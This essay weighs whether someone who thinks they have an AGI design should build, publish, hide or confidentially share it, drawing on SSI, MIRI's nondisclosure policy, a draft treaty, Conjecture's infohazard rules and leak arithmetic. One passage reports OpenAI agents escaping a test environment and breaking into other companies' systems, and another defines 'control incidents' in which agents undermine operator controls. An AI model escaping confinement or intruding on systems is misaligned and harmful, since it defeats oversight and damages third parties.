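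### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

In the same document, Yudkowsky said that if he had a lot of money, he would try to get a serious project out of OpenAI by picking the researchers who could pass his screening and founding a separate organisation with them. Something a little like this happened in 2024, though not on Yudkowsky's terms. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had joined a failed attempt by its board to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* that Sutskever then started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), a company devoted to safe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field.

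SSI says it has one goal and one product. It plans to develop capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead", so that it can "scale in peace". This business plan applies the "better us than them" argument. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quoted Sutskever as saying that he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not as in trust and safety, the internet companies' term for moderation work. SSI has not said how anyone would measure whether safety was ahead.

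SSI's secrecy would satisfy many originators. In 2025, JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had about 20 employees, discouraged them from mentioning it on LinkedIn, and made job candidates leave their phones in a cage that blocks signals. The company said it would release nothing until it had superintelligence. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one OpenAI was on. Outsiders could not judge whether he had, but investors funded the company anyway, presumably because of his record, and an unknown programmer who made the same claim would not get the money.

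In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would supply systems to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put the investment at a reported $5 billion. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, put SSI's total reported funding at $8 billion and noted an earlier valuation of $32 billion. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that SSI had published no research in its first two years.

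Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August that SSI's staff had grown to more than 50 and that one investor expected the company to launch its first model within days. SSI seems not to have released one publicly by early October. If SSI sells a model before it has superintelligence, it will have given up part of its original plan.

SSI shows that a small group can raise enormous sums to build in private, but it is much weaker evidence that building in private is safe. Its secrecy protects its ideas but also keeps outsiders from finding out whether it is doing excellent alignment work or very little.

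### Every group thinks it is the careful one

Before founding SSI, Sutskever joined OpenAI in 2015, attracted by the idea of a nonprofit that would develop AGI for the public benefit. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had been trying to build a safe lead until Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, set off "an openness fad and an arms race". When SSI appeared, a reader on another forum wondered whether it was becoming a pattern for an engineer to leave an AI company to start a safer one, only for commercial pressure to take over and the race to gain another competitor.

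Nearly all of the founders believed they were the careful ones, so the belief is poor evidence that any of them was, though each may have been sincere and one may have been right. Yudkowsky's own list has the same weakness. He said that getting the right mindset into a new project essentially meant trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, though he wouldn't rule out a project led by Christiano. That may have been an accurate assessment of the field in 2017, but a reader who didn't already trust him had no way to check it.

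One argument for building is that if everyone who worries about safety stays out, only people who don't worry will build. This is a fair defence for a company that joins a race already under way, since the race would go on without it. It is weaker for someone whose design nobody else has. By building it, they may start a second race that would otherwise have begun years later or not at all.

### Funders and staff

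MrLight expected a funder to control part of the result, and he may have underestimated how much. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he soon returned, and Globes credits the investors with reinstating him. An originator who keeps a majority of the votes could lose control in the same way if the money and the computers belong to someone else.

SSI said at the start that its business model would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Two years later, according to Globes, some of its investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of its largest backers also supplies its chips. SSI has reportedly shared some of its research with NVIDIA, so protecting that research no longer depends only on SSI's own precautions.

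Employees can leave with what they know. Daniel Gross, SSI's co-founder and chief executive, left in June 2025 to join Meta, which was then recruiting leading AI researchers, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*. Sutskever said SSI would stay independent. There is no sign that Gross passed on any secrets, but a rival may need only a hint about which direction to try.

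A careful builder who decides to stop may not prevent others from continuing. One LessWrong user with a possible route to AGI planned to get early results, take them to Yudkowsky, OpenAI or others like them, and halt if the safety team did not approve further work. Another user asked what would then prevent other laboratories from continuing, perhaps with help from frustrated researchers who saw a chance at fame. The first user proposed strict secrecy and hiring people who shared the project's aims, but agreed that this might not work.

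Pausing puts even large companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards. A small project with a unique design might lose less by pausing, since nobody else would be working on the same thing. It would lose that advantage if one of its researchers grew impatient and took the idea elsewhere.

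## The case for telling nobody

Someone who tells nobody about their design has no funder to satisfy and no staff who might leave with the idea. One LessWrong commenter, replying to the user whose architecture looked buildable in three to five years, said they also had views about what current AI lacked and which research was most likely to lead to AGI, but kept them to themselves. The commenter called sharing such views "all downside", because it would bring AGI a little closer if they were right and probably make no difference if they were wrong.

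### The all-downside argument

The argument fits in a small table:

| | The design works | The design doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Share it | AGI comes sooner, with less time to make it safe | Probably nothing |
| Tell nobody | No change | No change |

In the table, silence is better if the design works and no worse if it doesn't, so the originator should keep quiet however unlikely the design is to work. MrLight couldn't choose because he didn't know whether he was right, but if the table is complete, he doesn't need to know.

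But the table leaves out two benefits of publishing. Someone may correct a design that fails, and safety researchers may get time to prepare for one that works. Silence leaves everything unchanged only if nobody else finds the design. The table also leaves out a point in favour of silence, that a design can fail as a whole and still contain a part that helps someone build more powerful AI.

With these effects included, silence is no longer automatically better, and the choice depends on the odds and stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the design works, *H* the net harm of sharing it if it works, and *B* the benefit of sharing it if it doesn't. Silence is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. Suppose again that one design in a thousand works, and that sharing a working one would raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by one in a million. Then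 *H* is 8,000 expected deaths, and *p* × *H* is 8. (1 − *p*) × *B* is little more than a few years of one person's time, so silence is still much better.

But if sharing a working design would let safety researchers lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, the case for sharing is just as strong by the same arithmetic. So the choice depends much less on whether the design works than on whether sharing a working design would do more harm than good. The commenter partly allowed for this, and was willing to reconsider if some safety work turned out to depend on the ideas, but the people doing that work would not know there was anyone to ask.

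The table also leaves out the benefits of an earlier AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If someone could have made the design safe, hiding it also means that people die whom it could have saved. People who favour silence can accept this. MIRI, which adopted a form of silence, thinks that never building AGI would be a tragedy on the same scale as AGI wiping out humanity. It wanted more time to learn how to build one safely.

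### MIRI's policy of 2018

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a way to build AI systems that people could understand and align from the start. It hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI, which adjusts a neural network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. In November 2018, MIRI announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release them only when it expected a specific benefit to safety.

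Some of MIRI's reasons had little to do with danger. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. Nate Soares, who wrote much of the announcement, compared this work to the laboratory notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, which became far more useful once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations. MIRI's researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew nothing would get out. In public work they had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered, which might include ideas they needed. Under the new policy they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to tell anyone else.

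MIRI was also worried that alignment research might help people build more powerful AI. Soares explained this with two examples from mathematics, the first of which was interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so errors can build up over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, the computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of a single value. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. Users learn how large the error could be, but they don't get the answer any faster. If a safety insight is like this, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible, because it would make AI systems more trustworthy without making them more powerful.

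Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself and a programmer can write software that does so without thinking much about probability. An insight like this might help with alignment and then, five or ten years later, lead someone else to a more powerful kind of AI. MIRI thought it was very hard to tell in advance what an insight would lead to, so it preferred to wait, possibly for a long time.

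An AGI design is riskier to publish than either of these because it already describes how to build the dangerous system, so MIRI's caution applies to it even more strongly. Soares said the worry mattered less if AGI was close, since a new basic insight would have little time to influence how people built it. In late 2026 that may be true of an abstract theory of intelligence, but not of a design that a large developer could try next month.

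MIRI said it expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, help people working elsewhere, get useful criticism from outsiders and raise money. Keeping the work private would also create social and practical difficulties. MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and expected to live with most of the other problems. It also recognized that the longer it held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to have found it themselves.

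A person who isn't trying to build anything can ignore the harm secrecy does to recruitment and fundraising. Losing outside criticism is worse for them than it was for MIRI, because MIRI's researchers could still find mistakes in each other's work.

### How the research turned out

MIRI had expected secrecy to speed up its research considerably. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had lost hope partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought was left before AGI. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI told its supporters that it was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches.

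This is weak evidence against secrecy, because Soares did not name it as a cause and nobody ran an open version of the project for comparison. MIRI was also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals others were pursuing in public. But MIRI had kept most of its work to itself, so outsiders could not tell which of Soares's explanations was right, and another group could spend years repeating the same mistakes. If the theory was wrong, there may have been nothing dangerous to hide. MIRI could not have known that in 2018, and someone with an untested design cannot know it either.

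Under the policy, MIRI still published some theoretical work, including a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents, and it could share a result with selected groups if it saw a good reason to.

### A draft ban on publishing

By 2025 people at MIRI had gone from keeping their own research private to also wanting governments to stop other people's. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that anyone who built a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding would cause human extinction. If they are right, the builder's good intentions hardly matter, and someone who comes up with a design has no reason to hurry to build it first.

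Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposed a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it worldwide. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and training one with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Owners of computing clusters more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

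Someone with a laptop is far below these limits, so the articles on research matter more to them. Article VIII would restrict research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make violations harder to detect. It names four kinds:

1. better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs;
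2. ways of training AI across many scattered computers so that nobody needs a monitored facility, or of evading the limits on training;
3. better ways of making AI chips;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would class restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and prevent anyone on their territory from doing prohibited research. They would promise not to assist or share prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Under Article IX, each government would set penalties severe enough to deter its researchers from doing restricted work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting the publication and funding of research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

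Article IX also covers people who discover something dangerous by accident. Each government would set up a secure way to report and contain these "inadvertent discoveries" and share the reports with the international body. An originator who complied would therefore have to tell someone, though only in confidence.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the book's website, is stricter about unusual designs. It would restrict all research into kinds of AI "beyond machine learning", whereas Scher and colleagues would restrict such work only if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence or undermine verification. The website's version could restrict an originator's work on an entirely new approach even if the design was hopeless.

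Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they don't think limits on computing power can work without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and nobody would be monitoring training runs that small. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If an approach other than deep learning succeeded, it might need so little computing power that an agreement to limit it would fail.

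This makes a strong case against publishing a design that runs on cheap hardware, at least if such an agreement exists, which it doesn't yet. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for it, and repeated this when the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. For now an originator has no agency to report to. Without a ban, one person's silence also achieves less, since everyone else can keep improving their algorithms. Even with a ban, officials would struggle to find a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers, so enforcement would depend partly on those people choosing to comply.

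Scher and colleagues draw on American law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, created it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid a patent applicant to publish or even use an invention that affects national security. An originator who tries to patent an AGI design in the United States might therefore lose the choice of whether to publish it.

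### The calls for delay in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI systems doing AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control them. Their one request, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they were asking for the ability to slow down, not for a pause.

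The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman saying OpenAI might have to pace development to give society "enough time" to "harden" against new capabilities.

Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down went further. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two", if developers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a sequel quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks many years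 of delay are necessary. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate a deal, and names MIRI's draft as one option.

These people were discussing large companies and governments, and none of them told outsiders to keep their designs secret. Amodei even wants companies to be more open in one way, by having independent evaluators inside each company with much the same access as its employees. Still, if an extra year or two is as valuable as he thinks, it would be strange to publish a design that might take that time away.

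Delay also hurts an originator less than a company, which may lose ground to its rivals if it slows down alone. That is why the signatories wanted help from governments. An originator can stay silent even if nobody else cooperates. The extra time is useful only if other people spend it on safety, though, and they would have to do that work without any information about the design.

### Checking, warning and keeping the secret

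Someone who keeps a design secret can still test it in some ways, by looking for similar ideas that failed or by running a small version in private. LessWrong users have disagreed about whether running a small version is safe. One argued that it was, provided the program had little computing power and no connection to important systems. Another replied that someone might see it and scale it up, and that if it worked, its maker would want to do the same. For a person working in secret, the maker's own temptation is probably the greater danger, because a good result makes a larger experiment much more attractive and there is no colleague to object.

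Someone willing to drop the idea doesn't need a test. A person who stays silent but spends the next ten years on the design gets little of the safety that silence was supposed to provide. They will either have wasted much of their career on a design that fails or have built an AGI in secret, with the dangers Kokotajlo described.

Silence also keeps useful information from other people. The limits in MIRI's draft agreement assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power. An originator whose design would run on a few ordinary machines has reason to think that assumption is wrong, and governments relying on it would be monitoring the wrong computers. The originator could warn them without describing the design, but officials would probably ignore a stranger who offered no evidence. If they believed the warning, news of it might lead other people to look for such a design.

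Finally, few people can keep an exciting idea to themselves for years. *ICA Simulacra* appeared after its author had stayed silent for about a year. The commenter who thought sharing was all downside admitted hinting at earlier versions of the ideas in writing about safety. Staying quiet gets harder when a company wins praise for something similar, or when the person with the idea needs money.

Keeping the design secret may be worthwhile even if it eventually gets out. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that this happens. The chance that it gets out within ten years is then about 65%, but on average it will stay secret for about ten years, far longer than the delay Amodei hopes for. Whether this delays AGI depends on what others discover in the meantime. When the design gets out, developers will have cheaper computing power and better tools for building it, while safety researchers will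 be seeing it for the first time.

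## The case for telling a few chosen people

An inventor who tells two or three people about the design in confidence can get criticism they would miss by staying silent, without making it public. Many people who think about the problem settle on this option. It works only if the right people pay attention and then keep quiet, and an unknown inventor can't count on either.

*What to do after inventing AGI?* imagines a research team that trains a neural network with 1 billion parameters and finds it more generally intelligent than GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion. The team concludes that a version with 100 billion parameters would very likely surpass human intelligence and would cost a few million dollars to train. It expects that publishing the design would start an arms race, and that its own government would make it build an AGI as fast as possible despite the team's worries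 about safety. The person who asked the question had looked for advice or an organisation to contact and found neither.

For this kind of problem, one forum user recommended publishing nothing and asking prominent alignment researchers for ideas, preferably through someone who knew them. Another said the inventor should email one person at each of up to three leading safety organisations and explain precisely why they thought they had built a general intelligence. The email should include test scores for models of several sizes, the computing budget and how the training went. This would show that the sender wasn't a crank while giving away very little, and cranks who followed the same advice wouldn't waste much of the researchers' time.

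Even well-chosen confidants may have no plan. The user who recommended approaching prominent researchers thought everyone was probably doomed if AGI really had arrived. That user could suggest only long shots, such as hastily building a system that models what people want.

A researcher on a 2017 podcast recommended telling people gradually, the way software companies give a new feature to a few users before releasing it to everyone. Someone with a possibly dangerous idea would first ask three trusted people who reason well about human extinction, let them think for a few days, and then slowly tell more people. Unlike a software company, the originator can't withdraw a bad release. The researcher thought even a 1% chance of catastrophe justified this much trouble. If 100 people each release an idea with an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one idea does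 is about 63%.

### Proving the claim before revealing the design

Safety researchers hear from many people who wrongly believe they have found AGI, so a stranger has to give them a reason to read on. The originator can start with the evidence that reveals least about the method, which is results on tests the recipient chooses, and then share the computing budget, how performance changes with scale, a demonstration, and finally the design itself. If the recipient finds a fatal problem along the way, the originator can keep the rest secret.

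The recipient should choose the tests, because inventors tend to pick ones their system does well on, and the answers may have been in its training data. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in July 2026 to score models on private data. A researcher can do the same on a small scale by writing fifty new problems and emailing them to the inventor. As of 2026, however, commercial models can solve many hard problems, and the inventor's program may be calling one of them. The problems therefore need to be ones that commercial models fail, or that the new system can solve with far less computing power.

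The originator also has to tell recipients how many attempts each score allowed, because a score is almost meaningless without that number. A common measure for programming tasks is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves the problem. A system with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 20% but a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

A small computing budget can make an ordinary score remarkable. A system that only matched GPT-3 would impress few people in 2026, but it would impress many people if it had cost fifty dollars to train. The recipient can check the figure against rental invoices and training logs. The budget also helps show whether a hobbyist could repeat the work, and therefore how worried to be.

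One good result may be luck, so the originator should next show how performance changes as the system gets bigger or trains for longer. The imagined team used one model to forecast the performance of another a hundred times its size. Its case would have been stronger with several models of increasing size whose scores improved steadily. Better still, the originator can predict the next model's score and send the prediction to the recipient before training the model. Each larger model may also be closer to the dangerous system, so the two should agree beforehand on where to stop.

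In a demonstration, the recipient watches the program solve new problems on a computer with no network connection, so that the program can't consult a commercial model. The originator should keep the computer, because anyone with a copy of the program can study it or run it. MrLight expected to lose control of his program, so in his case a successful demonstration would itself have been the disaster.

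An originator who worries about credit can send a cryptographic hash of the written design, a short code computed from the text, with the first email. The recipient can't work out the design from the hash, but can later use it to confirm that the originator had written exactly that text by that date. The hash doesn't show that the design works.

Even the early steps give something away, since a recipient who sees good results learns that there is something to look for. The recipient may also learn from what the originator refuses to discuss. *Can knowledge hurt you* gives the example of the Smyth report, a general account of the atomic bomb that Manhattan Project scientists published in 1945. A few sentences in the first public edition, about how certain products of fission made further fission harder, were missing from the second. A well-prepared rival who compared the editions could see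 that this mattered.

Someone with only an idea has no results to send, but they can name the topic and ask whether anyone has tried it, as drocta did. They can also describe the one component they think is most likely to fail. If a researcher shows that it can't work, the other components can stay private. If the researcher finds no flaw, the originator has learned much less and will have to run a small experiment or reveal more.

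### Whom to tell

| Recipient | What they can check | What they may want | Channel in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable friend | Obvious mistakes and earlier attempts | To be kind, or to join in | Conversation |
| Safety researcher | Whether the evidence is sound and what could go wrong | Less risk, but also ideas for their own work | An email or an introduction |
| Large developer | Whether the design works at full scale | To use it before rivals do | Personal contacts and recruitment |
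| Government institute | How a working system behaves | National security, and perhaps national advantage | Reports about incidents, not designs |

A friend who knows the field is often the best person to tell first, because most designs have faults that such a friend can spot. The person doesn't have to be famous. One LessWrong user advised an anxious inventor to message someone who wrote insightful posts but didn't seem too busy, and offered to be that person. But friends can be too kind, and they may miss faults that a specialist would notice.

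Safety researchers are better judges, but they have research of their own. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that they keep what they are told secret if the person who told them thinks it is dangerous, even if they disagree. (An exfohazard is information that endangers the world if it spreads.) They may still share what they learned independently, but this exception is hard to apply. A researcher may half-remember what they were told, start similar work, rediscover the idea and publish it, sincerely believing that they found it alone.

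It is also hard to find out who can keep a secret. In a conversation about confidentiality, johnswentworth and Raemon discussed how a large part of keeping a secret is hiding that it exists. The people who are best at it therefore can't give examples of secrets they have kept. An originator can at least rule out anyone who has told them other people's secrets.

A large developer could find out whether the design works, but it would have strong reasons to use it and the means to do so quickly. Many companies refuse unsolicited inventions, partly to avoid accusations of theft, and their channels for outside security researchers are meant for reporting flaws in their own products. So an originator would probably have to know someone at the developer, and that person might have a duty to tell their employer. Some originators will tell a developer without meaning to, by pasting the design into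 its chatbot and asking whether it would work.

In the United States, the natural government body to approach is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The center hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the government recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, so anything an originator tells the center may also reach the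 White House.

The center does take some reports. In October 2026 it issued voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies asked organisations to report "control incidents" and near-misses to the center and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. A design that nobody has run can't have caused one. An official might still read an email about the design, but the guidance doesn't describe what would happen next.

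Other official plans also concern existing models. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but didn't release it. Senators Cantwell and Rounds want mandatory standards and independent tests (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Britain's AI Security Institute has more money for testing models, but it doesn't seem to advertise a channel for unbuilt designs either.

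All this favours a safety researcher as the first expert to approach, after a friend has checked the design for obvious mistakes. A convinced researcher can vouch for the originator to a government or a developer, and officials are much more likely to read an email from someone they know. Going straight to a developer makes sense mainly if the originator already trusts someone there to keep the design from colleagues who would build it.

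### Borrowing the rules for software flaws

Security researchers face a similar choice when they discover a flaw in widely used software. They usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to write a fix. The vendor then releases the fix, and the finder publishes the details. The deadline stops the vendor from ignoring the problem, and publication gives users a reason to install the update.

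MadHatter (2023), in *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, proposed much the same procedure for dangerous discoveries in general. The discoverer would notify the relevant authorities through a secure channel and wait for permission to publish. If the authorities seemed to want the discovery for themselves, there would be a limit on how long they could delay publication. If they refused to engage at all, MadHatter would start from the 90-day wait that is standard before publishing a software vulnerability.

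Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, tested this with a hypothetical expert who finds an easy way to make a deadly new virus with widely available equipment. The expert tells the CDC, the American public health agency. It replies that it has been working on pandemic defences for decades and won't finish soon, and that publishing the instructions would be one of the worst things anyone has ever done. Nothing would have changed after 90 days, so Byrnes saw no reason ever to publish. MadHatter then settled on waiting "90 days, plus or minus a few decades", depending on conscience.

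Like the virus, an AGI design has no vendor who can patch it for everyone. Even if a developer worked out how to build it safely, careless builders could still use the original version. Once the deadline passed, the finder would be publishing instructions for something that nobody had fixed. In another of Byrnes's examples, someone finds a way to run a misaligned AGI on an ordinary graphics card but has no idea how to align it.

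MadHatter's better argument for a deadline was that the recipient might abuse the secret. Byrnes thought it absurd to worry that the CDC would release a virus, but MadHatter worried that if only governments and large companies had the best language models, they could use them to win public support for atrocities. A government that receives an AGI design in confidence could likewise start building it in secret. If it knew the design would become public after a year, it would have less to gain from this, but also a reason to hurry.

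Some parts of the practice are still useful. The originator can make first contact privately, use a secure channel and agree on a date when the people who know will meet again to decide what to do, with no presumption that they will publish. If a recipient never replies, the originator can try another. In 2023 MadHatter guessed that the NSA was the right American agency to tell about dangerous AI discoveries, but had no idea what a secure channel to it would look like. The NSA now has a centre that takes reports about AI, but only about incidents.

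### Conjecture's policy

Coordinated disclosure is mainly a plan for making a secret public. A group that expects to keep a secret for years needs rules for its own members. In 2022 Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, published its staff rules for handling information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers code and techniques that train networks faster. It also covers the fact that Conjecture is interested in someone else's published technique, because revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique.

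The policy labels each project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and the list includes a coordinator who knows about every secret project. Private information can go to named groups, such as another safety organisation. Each restricted project has a document that records who knows about it and which details they may share more widely.

Anyone on a secret project can propose telling another person. They first discuss it with the project's leader, then give everyone else on the list a chance to object. If someone objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also veto a unanimous choice. Moving a project from secret to private requires everyone's agreement. Making a private project public also requires the support of a strong majority of trusted outsiders, and Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano for this role.

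Much of the policy is about ordinary ways people reveal secrets by accident. It advises staff to share secrets by speaking rather than writing, to remember that online documents keep their old versions, to be especially careful around capabilities engineers, executives and public figures, and not to brag to romantic interests. Conjecture also recognised that secrecy is stressful and that a lonely person is more likely to talk. It considered letting someone who knew only the outline of a secret project support the people working on it.

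Before explaining the design, a lone originator could agree with each confidant on who else will know, who may add another person, and what anyone may say in public. Someone other than the originator could keep the list of who knows. This would prevent the common situation in which three confidants each decide on their own that it's safe to tell one more careful friend.

Conjecture's penalties for leaking don't transfer as well to an unknown originator. Conjecture can dismiss an employee who deliberately leaks, and it asked staff to sign non-disclosure agreements. Between organisations it relied mostly on reputation, because alignment is a small field and a person who betrays a secret will find it hard to get another. An unknown originator can do little to damage an established researcher's reputation. The originator could also ask for a signed agreement, but suing over a breach would be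 expensive and would not make the design secret again.

Readers of the policy found other problems. One thought consensus decisions would be too slow, with trusted outsiders taking months to answer questions that should take days. The same reader worried that Conjecture's chief executive would be the only person who knew every secret, with nobody to talk to about the whole picture, and suggested that two people should know everything. A second reader pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it becomes to get unanimous permission to relax the secrecy. Another complaint was that the policy explains how to handle dangerous ideas but gives little help in deciding which ideas are dangerous. Conjecture also said it wrote the policy to prevent accidental leaks, not to resist spies, but an originator whose design works may need protection from both.

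### How quickly a secret leaks

Conjecture had about 30 people in mind when it explained why it didn't share secrets with the whole company. If each has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

The same calculation applies to the people an originator tells. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of leaking the design, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

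| People told | 1% chance each | 5% chance each | 10% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |

Whom the originator tells matters as much as how many, because ten very discreet people are a smaller risk than three ordinary ones. But the originator can't measure anyone's discretion to within a few percentage points, and will probably overrate their friends'. The risk also grows with time. If each person has a 5% chance of leaking the design in a given year, the chance that at least one of three people leaks it is about 14% over one year and 54% over five. If each of the three tells one other person, six people know, and the one-year chance rises to about 26%.

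Each extra confidant also adds less benefit than the last. Suppose the design has a fatal flaw and each expert has an independent 60% chance of finding it. With three experts, the chance that at least one finds it is 94%. Going from three experts to ten raises that chance by only 6 percentage points, but it raises the chance of a leak by 26 points if each expert has an independent 5% chance of leaking the design. On these numbers, the advice to write to at most three organisations looks about right, though different guesses would give a different limit.

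Asking the experts one at a time saves effort when the design is flawed, because on average the originator would need to tell only about 1.6 of the three before someone found the flaw or the list ran out. It offers less protection against leaks when the design works, which is when a leak does the most damage, because nobody finds a fatal flaw and the originator goes on to tell all three. The originator can reduce this risk by stopping as soon as one expert is convinced and deciding with that person whether anyone else needs to know.

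### Employers, patents and secrecy orders

An employed originator may not own the design. Many technology companies' contracts give the employer whatever its staff invent. California exempts inventions that employees make entirely in their own time without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, but it lets the employer claim those that relate to its business or planned research. An engineer at an AI company who thinks of an AGI design in their own time may therefore have to hand it over to the company, and might break their contract by showing it to a safety organisation.

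A patent is a poor way to keep control of an AGI design. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that an American applicant must describe an invention in enough detail for someone with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it. The patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months. Applicants who won't seek patents abroad can opt out, but the office still publishes any patent it grants. The owner can then sue people who use the design without permission, but suing doesn't help much if one of them has already built an unsafe AGI.

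The application may also lead to an order under the Invention Secrecy Act. Section 181 of the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* lets the commissioner of patents show a worrying application to defence agencies. If an agency's head concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, a duty the patent office restated in a Federal Register (2025) notice. In peacetime, each order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor notes that the order also binds anyone else who knows of the invention, and that breaking it risks fines and prison. An order could therefore silence safety researchers whom the originator had already told.

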